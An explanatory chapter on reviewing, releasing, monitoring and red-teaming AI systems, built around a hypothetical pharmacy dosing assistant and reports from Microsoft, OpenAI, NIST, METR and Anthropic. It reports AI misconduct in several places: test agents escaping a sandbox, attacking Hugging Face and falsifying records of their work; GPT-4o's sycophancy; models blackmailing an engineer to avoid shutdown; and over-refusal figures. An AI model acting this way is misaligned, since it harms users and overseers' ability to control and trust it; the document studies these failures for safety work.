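The reviewer should receive the ranked list of risks, the measurements, a description of the safeguards and an account of the residual risk, because any one of these can mislead without the others. In the pharmacy example, suppose pharmacists read 500 conversations after the team added the filters and found no unsafe answers. A reviewer who saw only that result might approve the release, even though the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.6%. The reviewer would also learn from the description of the safeguards that both filters rely on the same record of the child's weight, which means the true rate may be nearer 0.41% than 0.23%.

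According to Microsoft's *7 takeaways from a year of building generative AI responsibly*, the company's central reviewers in 2024 looked at what each product team had done to map, measure and manage its risks, and at data from testing, threat modelling and red-teaming. The company found that reviewing releases centrally made it easier to detect weaknesses across its products.

The reviewer also needs a threshold. If every unsafe answer counts as dangerous, a rate of 0.23% is 23 times the pharmacy chain's limit of one in 10,000 conversations. The chain also has to decide whether the limit applies to the best estimate or to the upper bound. In the 500 conversations alone, the best estimate is zero, which passes, but the upper bound is 60 times the limit. It is better to decide this before the results come in, because a manager who has already announced a launch date will probably prefer the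 estimate.

The reviewer can approve the release, approve it with conditions, delay it or refuse it. One condition might be that a pharmacist answers every question about a child's dose. A delay would give the team time to add the table of maximum doses that only pharmacists can change. Refusal makes sense if no affordable safeguard would bring the rate near the limit. The chief pharmacist is a better reviewer than the launch manager, who gets the credit if the assistant opens on time. Here, the chief pharmacist delays the release until the team has added the table.

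### How Microsoft reviews its releases

From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, or about ten every working day. Employees answer factual questions, and the review system uses their answers to sort the products and features by risk level. This leaves experts more time for the riskiest cases. Microsoft doesn't report how often its quality checks catch a wrong answer.

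Microsoft also requires a Sensitive Use review if foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect a person's legal status or opportunities in life, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The pharmacy's assistant would need one, since a wrong dose can injure a child. Microsoft received more than 450 cases for this review in the same twelve months, nearly a quarter of all those submitted since 2019. More than 30% involved agents or other autonomous features. Nearly 30% were systems built for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were for healthcare and life sciences.

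Copilot Cowork needed a Sensitive Use review because it can act on a user's behalf, for example by sending emails and managing calendars. The reviewers and Microsoft's red team identified the main risks as jailbreaks, prompt injection, harmful content and inaccuracy. The product team then tested Cowork against these risks and added safeguards. Microsoft reports that the tests showed "a higher degree of resistance", but it gives no figures and doesn't say what it compared Cowork with.

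Microsoft first released Cowork in late March 2026 through its Frontier programme, which limited the number of users. General release followed in June, along with a document for users about Cowork's abilities and limits. The limited release was meant to expose real problems and show whether the safeguards worked. Microsoft hasn't described any problems it found during that stage, or said what result would have prevented general release.

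Microsoft also doesn't report how many of the 2,500 cases it refused, delayed or approved with conditions, so outsiders can't tell how often the review changes anything. A count of refusals would be hard to interpret, because teams submit cases partly to get expert guidance, and they may fix a weak product during the review or drop it before Microsoft refuses it. A count of the releases that changed substantially after review would be more informative.

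### Starting with a few users

Once the pharmacy's team has added the table of maximum doses, it hopes that the failure rate is no higher than the limit of 0.01%. The chain opens the assistant to 1% of its traffic for a week, which is 1,400 conversations, and pharmacists read them all. If the table has made no difference and the rate is still 0.23%, the probability that all 1,400 conversations are safe is (1 − 0.0023)<sup>1,400</sup>, or about 4%. So the week will probably expose a table that doesn't work. It can't confirm that the assistant meets the limit, as the chances of a week without any unsafe answers show:

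| Share of traffic for one week | Conversations | If the true rate is 0.23% | If it is 0.1% | If it is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,400 | 4% | 25% | 87% |
| 10% | 14,000 | Almost zero | Almost zero | 25% |
| 100% | 140,000 | Almost zero | Almost zero | Almost zero |

An assistant that fails ten times as often as the chain allows still has a one in four chance of completing the first week without an unsafe answer. A second week at 10% of traffic would almost certainly reveal the problem, but the pharmacists would have 2,000 conversations a day to read, which at a minute each is more than 33 hours of work. They could read only the conversations that the automated grader flags, about 60 a day at its false positive rate of 3%, but the grader misses one failure in ten.

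Starting small is useful mainly because it limits the damage from a large surprise. Suppose the filters and the table all fail to help with real customers, and the failure rate returns to 2.3%. At 1% of traffic, about 32 customers would get unsafe advice in the first week, compared with about 3,200 if the chain had opened the assistant to everyone.

The choice of early users also affects what a company learns. In May 2026, Microsoft opened Copilot Health to selected adults in the United States, the same kind of people who had taken part in its research before release. It gave its general-purpose model MAI-Thinking-1 to selected customers before a public preview in August. Starting with familiar users is cautious, but the results may not apply to other users. If the pharmacy chain began with a branch beside a university, it might get few questions about children.

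### OpenAI's sycophantic update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how a bad update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, passed the company's whole review, including a trial with a small number of users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's April 2025 update combined several changes meant to help the model make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a tendency to please users by flattering and agreeing with them. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made sycophancy worse.

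Before the release, automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving some users the new version while others kept the old one, and those who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for fabrication and deception, but it used those results mainly to track progress.

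OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model at length, which it calls a "vibe check". Some testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style, but nobody explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI then had to decide whether to withhold an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update because the trial users liked it, and later concluded that this was "the wrong call".

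The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the new model encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system message to reduce this behavior. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults.

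OpenAI then changed how it decides whether to release a model. It began adding tests for sycophancy and promised to treat deception, unreliability and problems with personality as reasons to block a release. It also committed to blocking releases based on testers' impressions or indirect measurements, even if an A/B test looks good. For some updates, it planned an earlier trial with volunteers who want to give detailed feedback. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it promised to announce even small updates in future.

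A larger trial probably wouldn't have helped, because OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the answers. The pharmacy chain could make the same mistake if it judged its first week by customer ratings, because a parent may well give a thumbs-up to a quick, confident answer that contains the wrong dose.

OpenAI's new rule still requires a difficult judgement. With enough testers, somebody will probably find something slightly odd about every update, and OpenAI doesn't say how strong a doubt has to be to stop a release. The people making that judgement also work for the company that wants to release the update.

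### Who should control the gate

A company knows its own product best and can act quickly, as OpenAI did when it changed the system message on a Sunday night. But it also loses money when it delays a release. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who co-leads the company's responsible AI council, argues that self-regulation is vital but "seldom sustains public trust" as a technology becomes more dangerous (BNN Bloomberg, *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI*, 2026).

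One alternative is to bring in outside auditors. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Microsoft did not sign. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the result as a continuation of self-regulation.

The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 each would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. One purpose of these controls, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, is to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for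 the controls, and they will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the commitments requires a company to get an auditor's approval before releasing a model.

The companies also have a lot of freedom in choosing an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its safety controls, agree on a narrow list of things to check, and publish a favourable report. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships, explain their methods and state what they left out. Desai runs a firm that sells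 such audits and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do them, but the objection is sound, because two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

Earlier pledges had similar weaknesses. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, 2025) examined the previous round, from 2023, and recommended making vague commitments more specific and companies' conduct more transparent to the public.

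Microsoft wants the government to control the release of the most advanced models. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) proposed combining companies' own tests with independent assessments and, for the most serious risks, government testing. Government testing would be mandatory before the most advanced models are released. Microsoft reasons that these models may have unfamiliar abilities and that governments have expertise and sensitive data that companies lack. Officials could start by demanding more information, tests or safeguards, and in severe cases could restrict access to computing power.

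Microsoft also wants officials to have, by mid-2027, the power to stop a release, according to *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* (Constantin, 2026). Smith compares this to how the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The comparison fits a new model better than one that its developer keeps changing.

Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, accuses Microsoft of double standards and of "pulling up the ladder" on smaller rivals. Smith had already called for licences for AI models in 2023, as BNN Bloomberg notes, so the proposal isn't a sudden change of position. Microsoft says the rules shouldn't burden smaller companies, or open-weight models below the frontier. But a small company that did reach the frontier would face the same tests as Microsoft, with far fewer people to prepare for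 them. Desai similarly warns that if audits are too expensive, smaller developers won't be able to take part.

Delay is another objection. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait* summarises several news reports on the plan. Smith accepts that agencies may lack skilled staff, work slowly or come under the influence of the companies they regulate, and suggests more public funding, objective regulators and court review. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, supports the argument that a slowdown would help China. The Trump administration opposes AI regulation, so the president would probably veto such a bill even if Congress passed it.

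Broad rules could also cover too much. Microsoft reports concern that overly broad or prescriptive regulation could slow innovation and the adoption of AI, although it adds that gaps in the rules could undermine trust. OpenAI's experience shows how hard it is to choose the right breadth. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If officials had to approve every update, they would have a lot to test, and urgent fixes might be delayed. If they tested only new models, they would not have tested the sycophantic update. Even if they had, tests designed to detect help with weapons or cyberattacks would probably have missed the sycophancy.

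## Overseeing systems in use and under test

In the operate stage, a team monitors the released system and responds when something goes wrong. Suppose the pharmacy's table of maximum doses worked, the assistant met its limit of one unsafe answer in 10,000 conversations, and the chain released the assistant to every customer. Three months later, a routine software update disconnects the table. The failure rate returns to 0.23%, or 46 unsafe answers a day, and nobody at the chain has reason to suspect a problem.

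### What each signal misses

The chain's logs record every conversation, including the model version and the leaflets behind each answer. An investigator can use them to work out how a failure happened, but only once something has prompted an investigation. Logs also contain only what engineers decided to record. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), adds that a system spread over many computers leaves fragments of its logs in different places. The chain might hold the customer's question while its cloud provider holds the list of leaflets the assistant retrieved.

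Engineers also watch dashboards. The team behind Ask Microsoft, an agent that answers customers' questions about Microsoft products, tracks response times, errors, usage and feedback, and can pause or roll back a change. Engineers can use these measures to quickly spot a service that has slowed down or crashed. But the measures would all look normal if a pharmacy assistant gave a wrong dose, because it would respond just as quickly.

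Customers can report problems that no engineer thought to look for, but a parent who believes a wrong answer has no reason to report it. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that people tend to answer automatic surveys only when they are unhappy. If one unsafe answer in fifty led to a complaint, the chain would receive about one such complaint a day, mixed in with complaints about late deliveries.

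Automated detectors can scan every conversation. Microsoft has built one that searches the logs of its Copilot assistant for attacks such as prompt injection and memory poisoning, including attacks that unfold over several messages. It works on past conversations as well as current ones, so when investigators learn of a new kind of attack, they can check whether anyone has already used it. But a detector finds only the kinds of failure it was built to find, so people also have to read a random sample of conversations to find other kinds.

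### Looking for 46 failures in 20,000 conversations

The chain runs the automated grader from its tests on every live conversation and sends the flagged ones to pharmacists. If the grader still catches 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 3% of safe ones, the faulty update changes its daily results as follows:

| | Before the update (0.01% unsafe) | After the update (0.23% unsafe) |
|---|---|---|
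| Unsafe answers | 2 | 46 |
| Unsafe answers flagged | About 2 | 41 |
| Safe answers flagged | 600 | 599 |
| Total flagged | 602 | 640 |
| Flagged conversations per real failure | About 330 | About 15 |

After the update, pharmacists read about 15 flagged conversations for each failure they find. At a minute each, reading 640 conversations takes nearly 11 hours, which is more than one full-time job.

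The total number of flags is a poor warning sign. Unsafe answers have become 23 times as common, but the total has risen by only 38, and it can easily change by 24 from one day to the next by chance alone. A manager who watched only the total might need several days to be sure that anything had changed. The pharmacists would know on the first day, because they would confirm 41 failures instead of the usual two.

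They could save time by reading a random quarter of the flagged conversations. That would take less than three hours and still turn up about ten failures on the first day, more than enough to raise the alarm. But finding everyone affected takes much more work than noticing the problem, and with only a quarter read, nobody would contact the other 31 customers whose unsafe answers the grader had flagged.

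The grader also misses about five unsafe answers a day among the 19,360 conversations it passes. Pharmacists who read a random 200 of those conversations each day would find an unsafe answer about once every three weeks. Random sampling works better for common problems that have no detector. If the assistant began recommending a discontinued product in 2% of conversations, a daily sample of 200 would contain about four examples.

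Choosing conversations by topic may work better than using the grader. Suppose 400 conversations a day concern children's doses, and 40 of the 46 failures occur among them. Pharmacists who read all 400 would find one failure for every ten conversations, however bad the grader was, but they would miss the other six failures.

### How privacy limits logging

People tell a pharmacy about illnesses, pregnancies and their children, so the chain has good reason to store few conversations and let few people read them. Removing names doesn't fully protect customers' privacy. According to research on AI agents cited by Rao and colleagues, timestamps and details of an agent's activity could help an outsider identify its user. The law may also require consent before a company shares logs that contain personal data, which would make it harder for a deployer and a developer to investigate a failure together.

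Companies can protect privacy by studying conversations in bulk. Microsoft analysed 37.5 million conversations for a 2025 study of how people use Copilot. Software removed personal details and classifiers sorted the conversations, so no researcher read them. This method can show how use varies by device and time of day, but it wouldn't help a pharmacy find a child who had been given the wrong dose.

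Deleting logs early protects customers' data, but it can also prevent a company from warning them about a fault. If the chain deletes conversations after a week and discovers the disconnected table on the tenth day, it can't trace anyone who asked about a dose in the first three days. It could instead keep conversations for 90 days, store phone numbers separately, and allow staff to match the two only for safety warnings. A thief would then have more data to steal, but the chain could reach the people it had put at risk.

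### What NIST found missing

NIST calls monitoring after release "a crucial practice", but developers have no agreed way to do it. For NIST's report AI 800-4, Rao and colleagues held three workshops in 2025 with more than 200 participants and reviewed 87 papers. They divide monitoring into six areas: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure keeps running, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and how it affects society.

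To tell whether a system still works, a team needs to know how well it worked before and which of its current answers are correct. Participants said teams often know neither. Verified answers may arrive late, cost too much or not exist. This makes it hard to detect drift, a change over time in the system's performance or in the data it receives.

Companies also share information poorly with each other. A developer may not know how its customers use a model, and the customers can't see how the model works. Participants were unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. They also saw few incentives to report incidents, since much of the relevant information is proprietary. Even within a company, managers may not know that employees are using AI through personal accounts.

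Some harms are hard to recognize as incidents because each case is minor. If a pharmacy's AI assistant recommended a slightly stronger painkiller than necessary to thousands of people, a reviewer might find nothing wrong with any single conversation. Rao and colleagues found that such harms are hard to capture in incident databases. They also list basic questions that nobody has settled, such as who should monitor a system and how often. One participant asked whether "continuous" really means continuous.

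The report lists concerns, and its workshop comments come from written notes. Its literature search ended in June 2025, so it leaves out newer methods. It is good evidence that practitioners lack shared standards, but the pharmacy can't use it to work out which gap is most likely to hurt a customer.

### From an alert to a rollback

When a pharmacist confirms a failure, somebody has to decide how urgent it is. If the assistant recommended five times the right dose for a baby, the pharmacist should phone the parent within minutes. If it only failed to ask about other medicines, the case may be able to wait until later that day. Microsoft uses a "bug bar", which defines categories and severity levels for common AI vulnerabilities and content problems. A shared list like this makes two employees more likely to give similar reports the same priority.

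An incident playbook sets out in advance who does what. In 2025, Microsoft formalised playbooks on 13 topics. Its staff practise them in drills and tabletop exercises, where they talk through an imaginary incident. The pharmacy's playbook might allow the pharmacist on duty to switch off dosing answers at any hour, name the person who preserves the logs, and require shutdown after a set number of confirmed failures.

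To roll back a system, the team needs the last good version of everything that shapes its answers, including the prompt, the filters and the leaflets. This can take time, as when OpenAI spent about a day restoring GPT-4o. Meanwhile, the pharmacy can send every dosing question to a pharmacist. Developers of open-weight models can't roll back the copies that other people already hold. A participant in a NIST workshop described such models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

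A rollback does not help customers who have already received a wrong answer. If the chain discovers the fault after ten days, there will be about 460 such customers. Once engineers have reconnected the table of maximum doses, they can check the stored conversations against it and find every answer that exceeded a limit. This is much faster than having pharmacists read 6,400 flagged conversations, and it will also find overdoses that the grader missed. The pharmacists can then start phoning customers. If the fault had been in the model, the chain should also have told the developer, which might supply other pharmacies.

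### Microsoft's caseload and the missing audit entries

The Microsoft Security Response Center investigates problems that people report or the company discovers. Microsoft says that the center received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, of which more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. The company doesn't say how many of the 11,000 concerned AI, so these totals don't reveal what share of AI reports were serious. It classified the cases by impact:

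| Impact | Meaning | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Not a vulnerability | The report falls outside Microsoft's definition | 28.0% |
| Information disclosure | Someone could see data they shouldn't | 21.3% |
| AI-derived harm | The AI system's output or behaviour could cause harm | 13.0% |
| Spoofing | An attacker could pose as someone else | 7.8% |
| Not a safety harm | The report doesn't describe a safety problem | 7.4% |
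| Elevation of privilege | An attacker could gain extra permissions | 5.6% |
| Remote code execution | An attacker could run programs on the system | 5.0% |
| No repro | Investigators couldn't reproduce the problem | 4.5% |
| Defense in depth | A backup protection has a weakness | 2.7% |
| Tampering | An attacker could change data | 2.1% |
| Security feature bypass | An attacker could get around a protection | 1.9% |
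| Denial of service | An attacker could make the system unavailable | 0.6% |
| Repudiation | Someone could act and later deny it | 0.1% |

About 40% of the cases were not vulnerabilities, were not safety harms or could not be reproduced. The pharmacists' ratio is much worse, but they read everything the grader flags, whereas Microsoft's cases had already been sorted once. Microsoft describes the data as noisy and the percentages as directional. The percentages also depend on what people chose to investigate and report. For example, prompt injection remained common, and more reports involved coding assistants and instructions hidden in audio, images or QR codes. The increase could mean that attacks are spreading or that more researchers are looking for them.

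In one case, the monitoring itself was at fault. Microsoft 365 customers can search a central audit log of user and administrator activity for suspicious access. Outside researchers found that an attacker could use Copilot to open files without leaving an entry in this log.

Microsoft could investigate only because its separate logging platform had captured the activity. Its investigators analysed more than 90 million security logs to identify customers who might have been affected. They found no evidence of harm or confirmed exploitation, and the company repaired the audit log. But the records were Microsoft's, so customers had to rely on its account of what had happened to their files.

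### When models under test reach real systems

An unreleased assistant can't give the pharmacy chain's customers a wrong dose, but a model can do other harm before release. In 2026, AI models caused serious incidents while their developers were still testing them.

In July, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it did not intend to release. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. Agents running on these models escaped this environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

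*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that people had previously thought one or two agents were responsible. Many of the agents had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

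OpenAI's technical report shows that the company had several chances to step in earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On 5 July, after a shared service had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, added protections, and resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand the significance of the agents' messages.

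The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data had been affected. On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to investigate suspicious activity on its own infrastructure. The next day, its responders found stolen Hugging Face credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced, and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

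OpenAI had alerts, logs and people to examine them, but it seems to have lacked a firm rule for stopping a test and a reliable way for one team to report a worrying observation to people who could act on it. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It stopped ExploitGym, cut the research environment's access to outside networks, and on 25 July halted all training and use of the internal model. Its longer-term plan includes stronger containment and a central process for incident response. METR did not examine these remedies.

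OpenAI also plans to monitor the text in which models reason before they act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes this as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, but notes researchers' concern that changes in training could undermine it. METR found that agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsified passages. That figure is approximate because METR relied heavily on AI tools, which it calls often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. Even so, developers need at least one record that the system under test can't alter.

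Anthropic said in July that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

A model under test may have fewer safeguards than a released product. OpenAI says the guardrails in its products would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. Developers have good reason to switch such guardrails off during some tests, because leaving them on would make developers underestimate what a model can do. But with the guardrails off, they depend much more on containment and on the people watching the test.

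The pharmacy chain would face a smaller version of this problem if it tested an agent that reorders prescriptions. If somebody connected the test environment to the real ordering system by mistake, the warehouse could send medicine that no patient had requested. Before each run, an engineer should check that the agent can't reach the real system. The person on duty should also be able to stop the run before investigating an alert.

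## How findings pass from one stage to the next

A red-team finding starts as a single conversation. The pharmacy chain should then turn it into a defined risk, a set of test questions, a safeguard, a regression test and a monitoring rule. Different people usually do these jobs, each working from what the previous person wrote down, so a finding can get lost or distorted without anyone intending it.

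### From a transcript to a risk

The tester who noticed the confusion between pounds and kilograms has a transcript of one bad answer, and should check that the failure is real before passing it on. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes an automated red-teaming tool that reported many successful attacks. When the researchers read the answers, they found that most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The tool had counted them as successes because its scorer checked only for that phrase.

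False alarms can outnumber real failures when failures are rare, as with the pharmacy's automated grader. The researchers estimate that typical pattern-matching scorers flag about 90% of real successes and 30% of harmless answers. If 50 of 1,000 attacks succeed, such a scorer produces about 330 reports, of which only about one in seven is real, and an engineer who receives them may soon stop reading them.

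The tester should also find out how often the failure recurs, which *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) includes among its measures of a useful finding. If the assistant makes the mistake in three of fifty tries, an engineer who tries twice will probably see two correct answers and close the report. The report should therefore include the number of tries and the versions of the model and prompt, as well as the exact steps.

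Someone then has to describe the risk in general terms. "The assistant mistakes pounds for kilograms" is too narrow, and "the assistant gives unsafe advice" is too vague to act on. "The assistant calculates a dose from a measurement whose unit it has not confirmed" is better because it also covers teaspoons and millilitres. Microsoft keeps its central catalogue of risks aligned with its bug bar, the severity scale for reported problems. A common vocabulary helps staff recognise that a customer's complaint in June is about the same failure a tester found in January.

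### From a risk to a test set and a safeguard

The measurement team turns the definition into a few hundred questions with different ages, weights and medicines. This can easily remove whatever caused the failure. If the parent in the original conversation typed only "she's 33" and a template writer changes this to "she weighs 33 pounds", the assistant may pass every test. The team should keep the original conversation in the set, word for word. If the assistant no longer fails on it, the test setup may differ from the real application.

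The engineers receive the failing cases and instruct the assistant to confirm the unit before giving a dose. The team can lose track of the reason for the change at this stage. Six months later, a designer who wants shorter conversations might delete the question about units, unaware that it prevents overdoses. A note beside the instruction, with a link to the original finding, would make this less likely.

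### From a safeguard to a regression test

A regression test checks that a change has not brought back an old failure. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a fixed suite of important cases, including failures the team has already seen. The team reruns the suite when it changes the model, the prompt templates, the ranking of retrieved documents, or a large part of the document collection. It applies the same pass rules each time, allowing the wording of answers to change but checking for problems such as new factual errors or weakened refusals.

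That list of triggers would not have helped when a routine software update disconnected the pharmacy's table of maximum doses, because the model, prompt and leaflets all stayed the same. The chain needs to run its suite on the whole application, not just the model, after every software release.

The total score can also be misleading. Suppose the old version of the assistant passes 180 of 200 cases and the new one passes 186. The new version may have repaired ten cases and broken four. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) discusses such newly broken cases, or "negative flips", and notes that model providers rarely disclose them. It proposes grouping regression tests by type of risk and requiring a review whenever a group's results cross an agreed threshold. At the pharmacy, one broken case about children's doses might trigger a review even if the total had improved.

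The team also cannot reliably predict which cases a model update will break. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six model updates on six benchmarks. The new model's confidence in its answers was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, but comparisons between the two versions did better on harder mathematics and code. The pharmacy's safest course is to rerun the cases and read every answer that used to pass and now fails.

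*RADE* (2026) offers a simple measure of how much an update has changed a system's decisions:

drift = share of requests for which the type of outcome changes

The outcome might be an answer, a refusal, or a referral to a person. If, in 12 of 200 cases, the pharmacy's new version gives a dose where the old one asked a question, the drift is 6%, and somebody should read those 12 conversations. But if both versions give a dose and the new dose is twice as large, the drift is zero, so the team has to check the doses as well.

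Because a model's answers vary between runs, the team should run each important case many times. If an old failure has come back in one run out of ten, a single run will miss it 90% of the time, but thirty runs will miss it only about 4% of the time. Commey also recommends staying on a fixed model version where the provider allows it, so that the team controls when an update happens. Otherwise, the team may first learn of a regression from a complaint.

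### From an incident to a new risk

The finding also needs a monitoring rule, such as an alert whenever the assistant gives a child's dose in a conversation that never mentions a unit. Ordinary software can check this with little computing power, but the rule can miss errors that the original test would catch, because the testing team knows the child's true weight. In real use, a parent may type "33 kg" for a child who weighs 33 pounds, and the rule will not detect the mistake.

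When monitoring uncovers an incident, the team has to repair the fault and also add it to the list of risks. If the pharmacy chain only reconnects its table of maximum doses, another update could disconnect it again. The new risk is that a safeguard stops working while the assistant keeps answering. To test for it, the chain could run an invented conversation with an absurdly high dose through the application every hour and raise an alarm if the table fails to block the dose.

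Microsoft used what it learned from its 2025 AI incidents to adjust guardrails, especially in Copilot products that handle material written by users. It also built a testing platform from the lessons of the MAI-Image-1 launch and used it on MAI-Image-2. Its account of the incidents doesn't include how many led to a new test, which would be a good measure of whether findings from incidents are used in later testing.

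### When findings don't reach the engineers

Recipients may not act on a report they do not want, even if it is clear. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it, at technology companies, contractors, universities and government projects. In eleven of the interviews, red-teaming began only after developers had built the software, and in four it sometimes came just before release. A serious finding at that point means expensive rework and perhaps a missed launch.

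One contractor said that on the fifth day of a test, the boss hinted that the testers should "let the blue team win", meaning the defenders. Another had found a way to pause the sensors used by a weather-forecasting system. The organisation's leaders were furious and ordered the attacks to stop, and the defenders had no way to fix the flaw.

Some organisations prevented awkward findings by limiting what testers could look for. One outside expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and tried to make a government chatbot repeat them. A manager also told testers to avoid methods already published online, assuming engineers would have fixed those weaknesses, though regression tests exist to check this.

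Red teams were also small and junior. One project had six junior testers and seventeen senior engineers. Several testers had to suggest fixes as well as find problems. This can make a report more useful, but it could also discourage testers from reporting flaws they don't know how to fix.

Ren and colleagues recruited some participants through earlier interviewees. More than half had under a year's experience of red-teaming, and few could speak for the developers who received the findings. The interviews therefore show how organisations block findings but can't establish how often this happens. Ren and colleagues recommend involving red teams throughout development, when the design is easier to change. The pharmacy chain could also send red-team reports directly to the chief pharmacist and require a written reason for every finding the product team declines to fix.

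### Microsoft's "break-fix" cycle

In 2024, Microsoft followed findings all the way back into a model's training. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes how it prepared Phi-3, a family of language models that included one small enough to run on a phone. Each round had five steps:

1. The training team collected public safety datasets, improved them, and wrote new examples to address risks the red team had reported.
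2. It trained the model on this material, mixed with more general examples of good answers.
3. It tested different versions for safety and quality and chose which to send to the red team.
4. The red team attacked those versions.
5. The results of the tests and attacks showed which weaknesses the next round of training should address.

The red team worked independently of the training team. Its members posed as ordinary users who ask directly for harmful content and as moderately skilled attackers who use known tricks. They used both single messages and longer conversations, and they also checked the automated scores by hand.

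After several rounds, Microsoft ran a set of the red team's prompts on the models with and without the safety training. The training reduced harmful responses by 75% on average. The prompts were designed to provoke harm, so this figure doesn't measure how much safer the models became for ordinary users.

The figure may also overstate the effect of the training, since the training team wrote some of its examples in response to the red team's findings. Microsoft doesn't explain how closely the prompts in the final comparison resembled those behind the training data. If they were very similar, part of the fall may only mean that the models had learned to handle familiar requests. But much of the training data came from public sources, and the harms it covered did not necessarily match the red team's categories. Some of the improvement was therefore probably general, but nobody can tell how much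 from a single average.

In later tests of the Phi-3.5 models, Phi-3.5-MoE resisted common jailbreaks, but testers who used role-play over several messages could still get harmful content from it in all four languages they tried.

Microsoft concluded that repeated rounds were necessary and that a single round of training would have dealt with far fewer risks. That is plausible, but the published results compare models that had no safety training with models that had been through several rounds, so most of the improvement could have come in the first round. A better experiment would give two copies of a model the same amount of safety data, one all at once and the other in batches written after each round of attacks. A separate team would then attack both.

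Microsoft also measured unnecessary refusals with XSTest, a public set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones:

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.5% | 2.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 0.8% |

Phi-3-small refused nearly all the unsafe prompts, but it also refused more than a quarter of the safe ones. Models that refuse more unsafe prompts tend to refuse more safe ones too, although how many more varies a lot. Llama 3 refused slightly more unsafe prompts than Phi-3-medium but only about a fifth as many safe ones. A red team should therefore report unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers, or engineers will have little reason to reduce those refusals.

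### Training on the test

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) later examined how far this kind of repair carries over to other situations. It addressed a failure that researchers had found in tests of fictional dilemmas. In some of these, an AI agent could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and models from several companies, including Claude, sometimes did.

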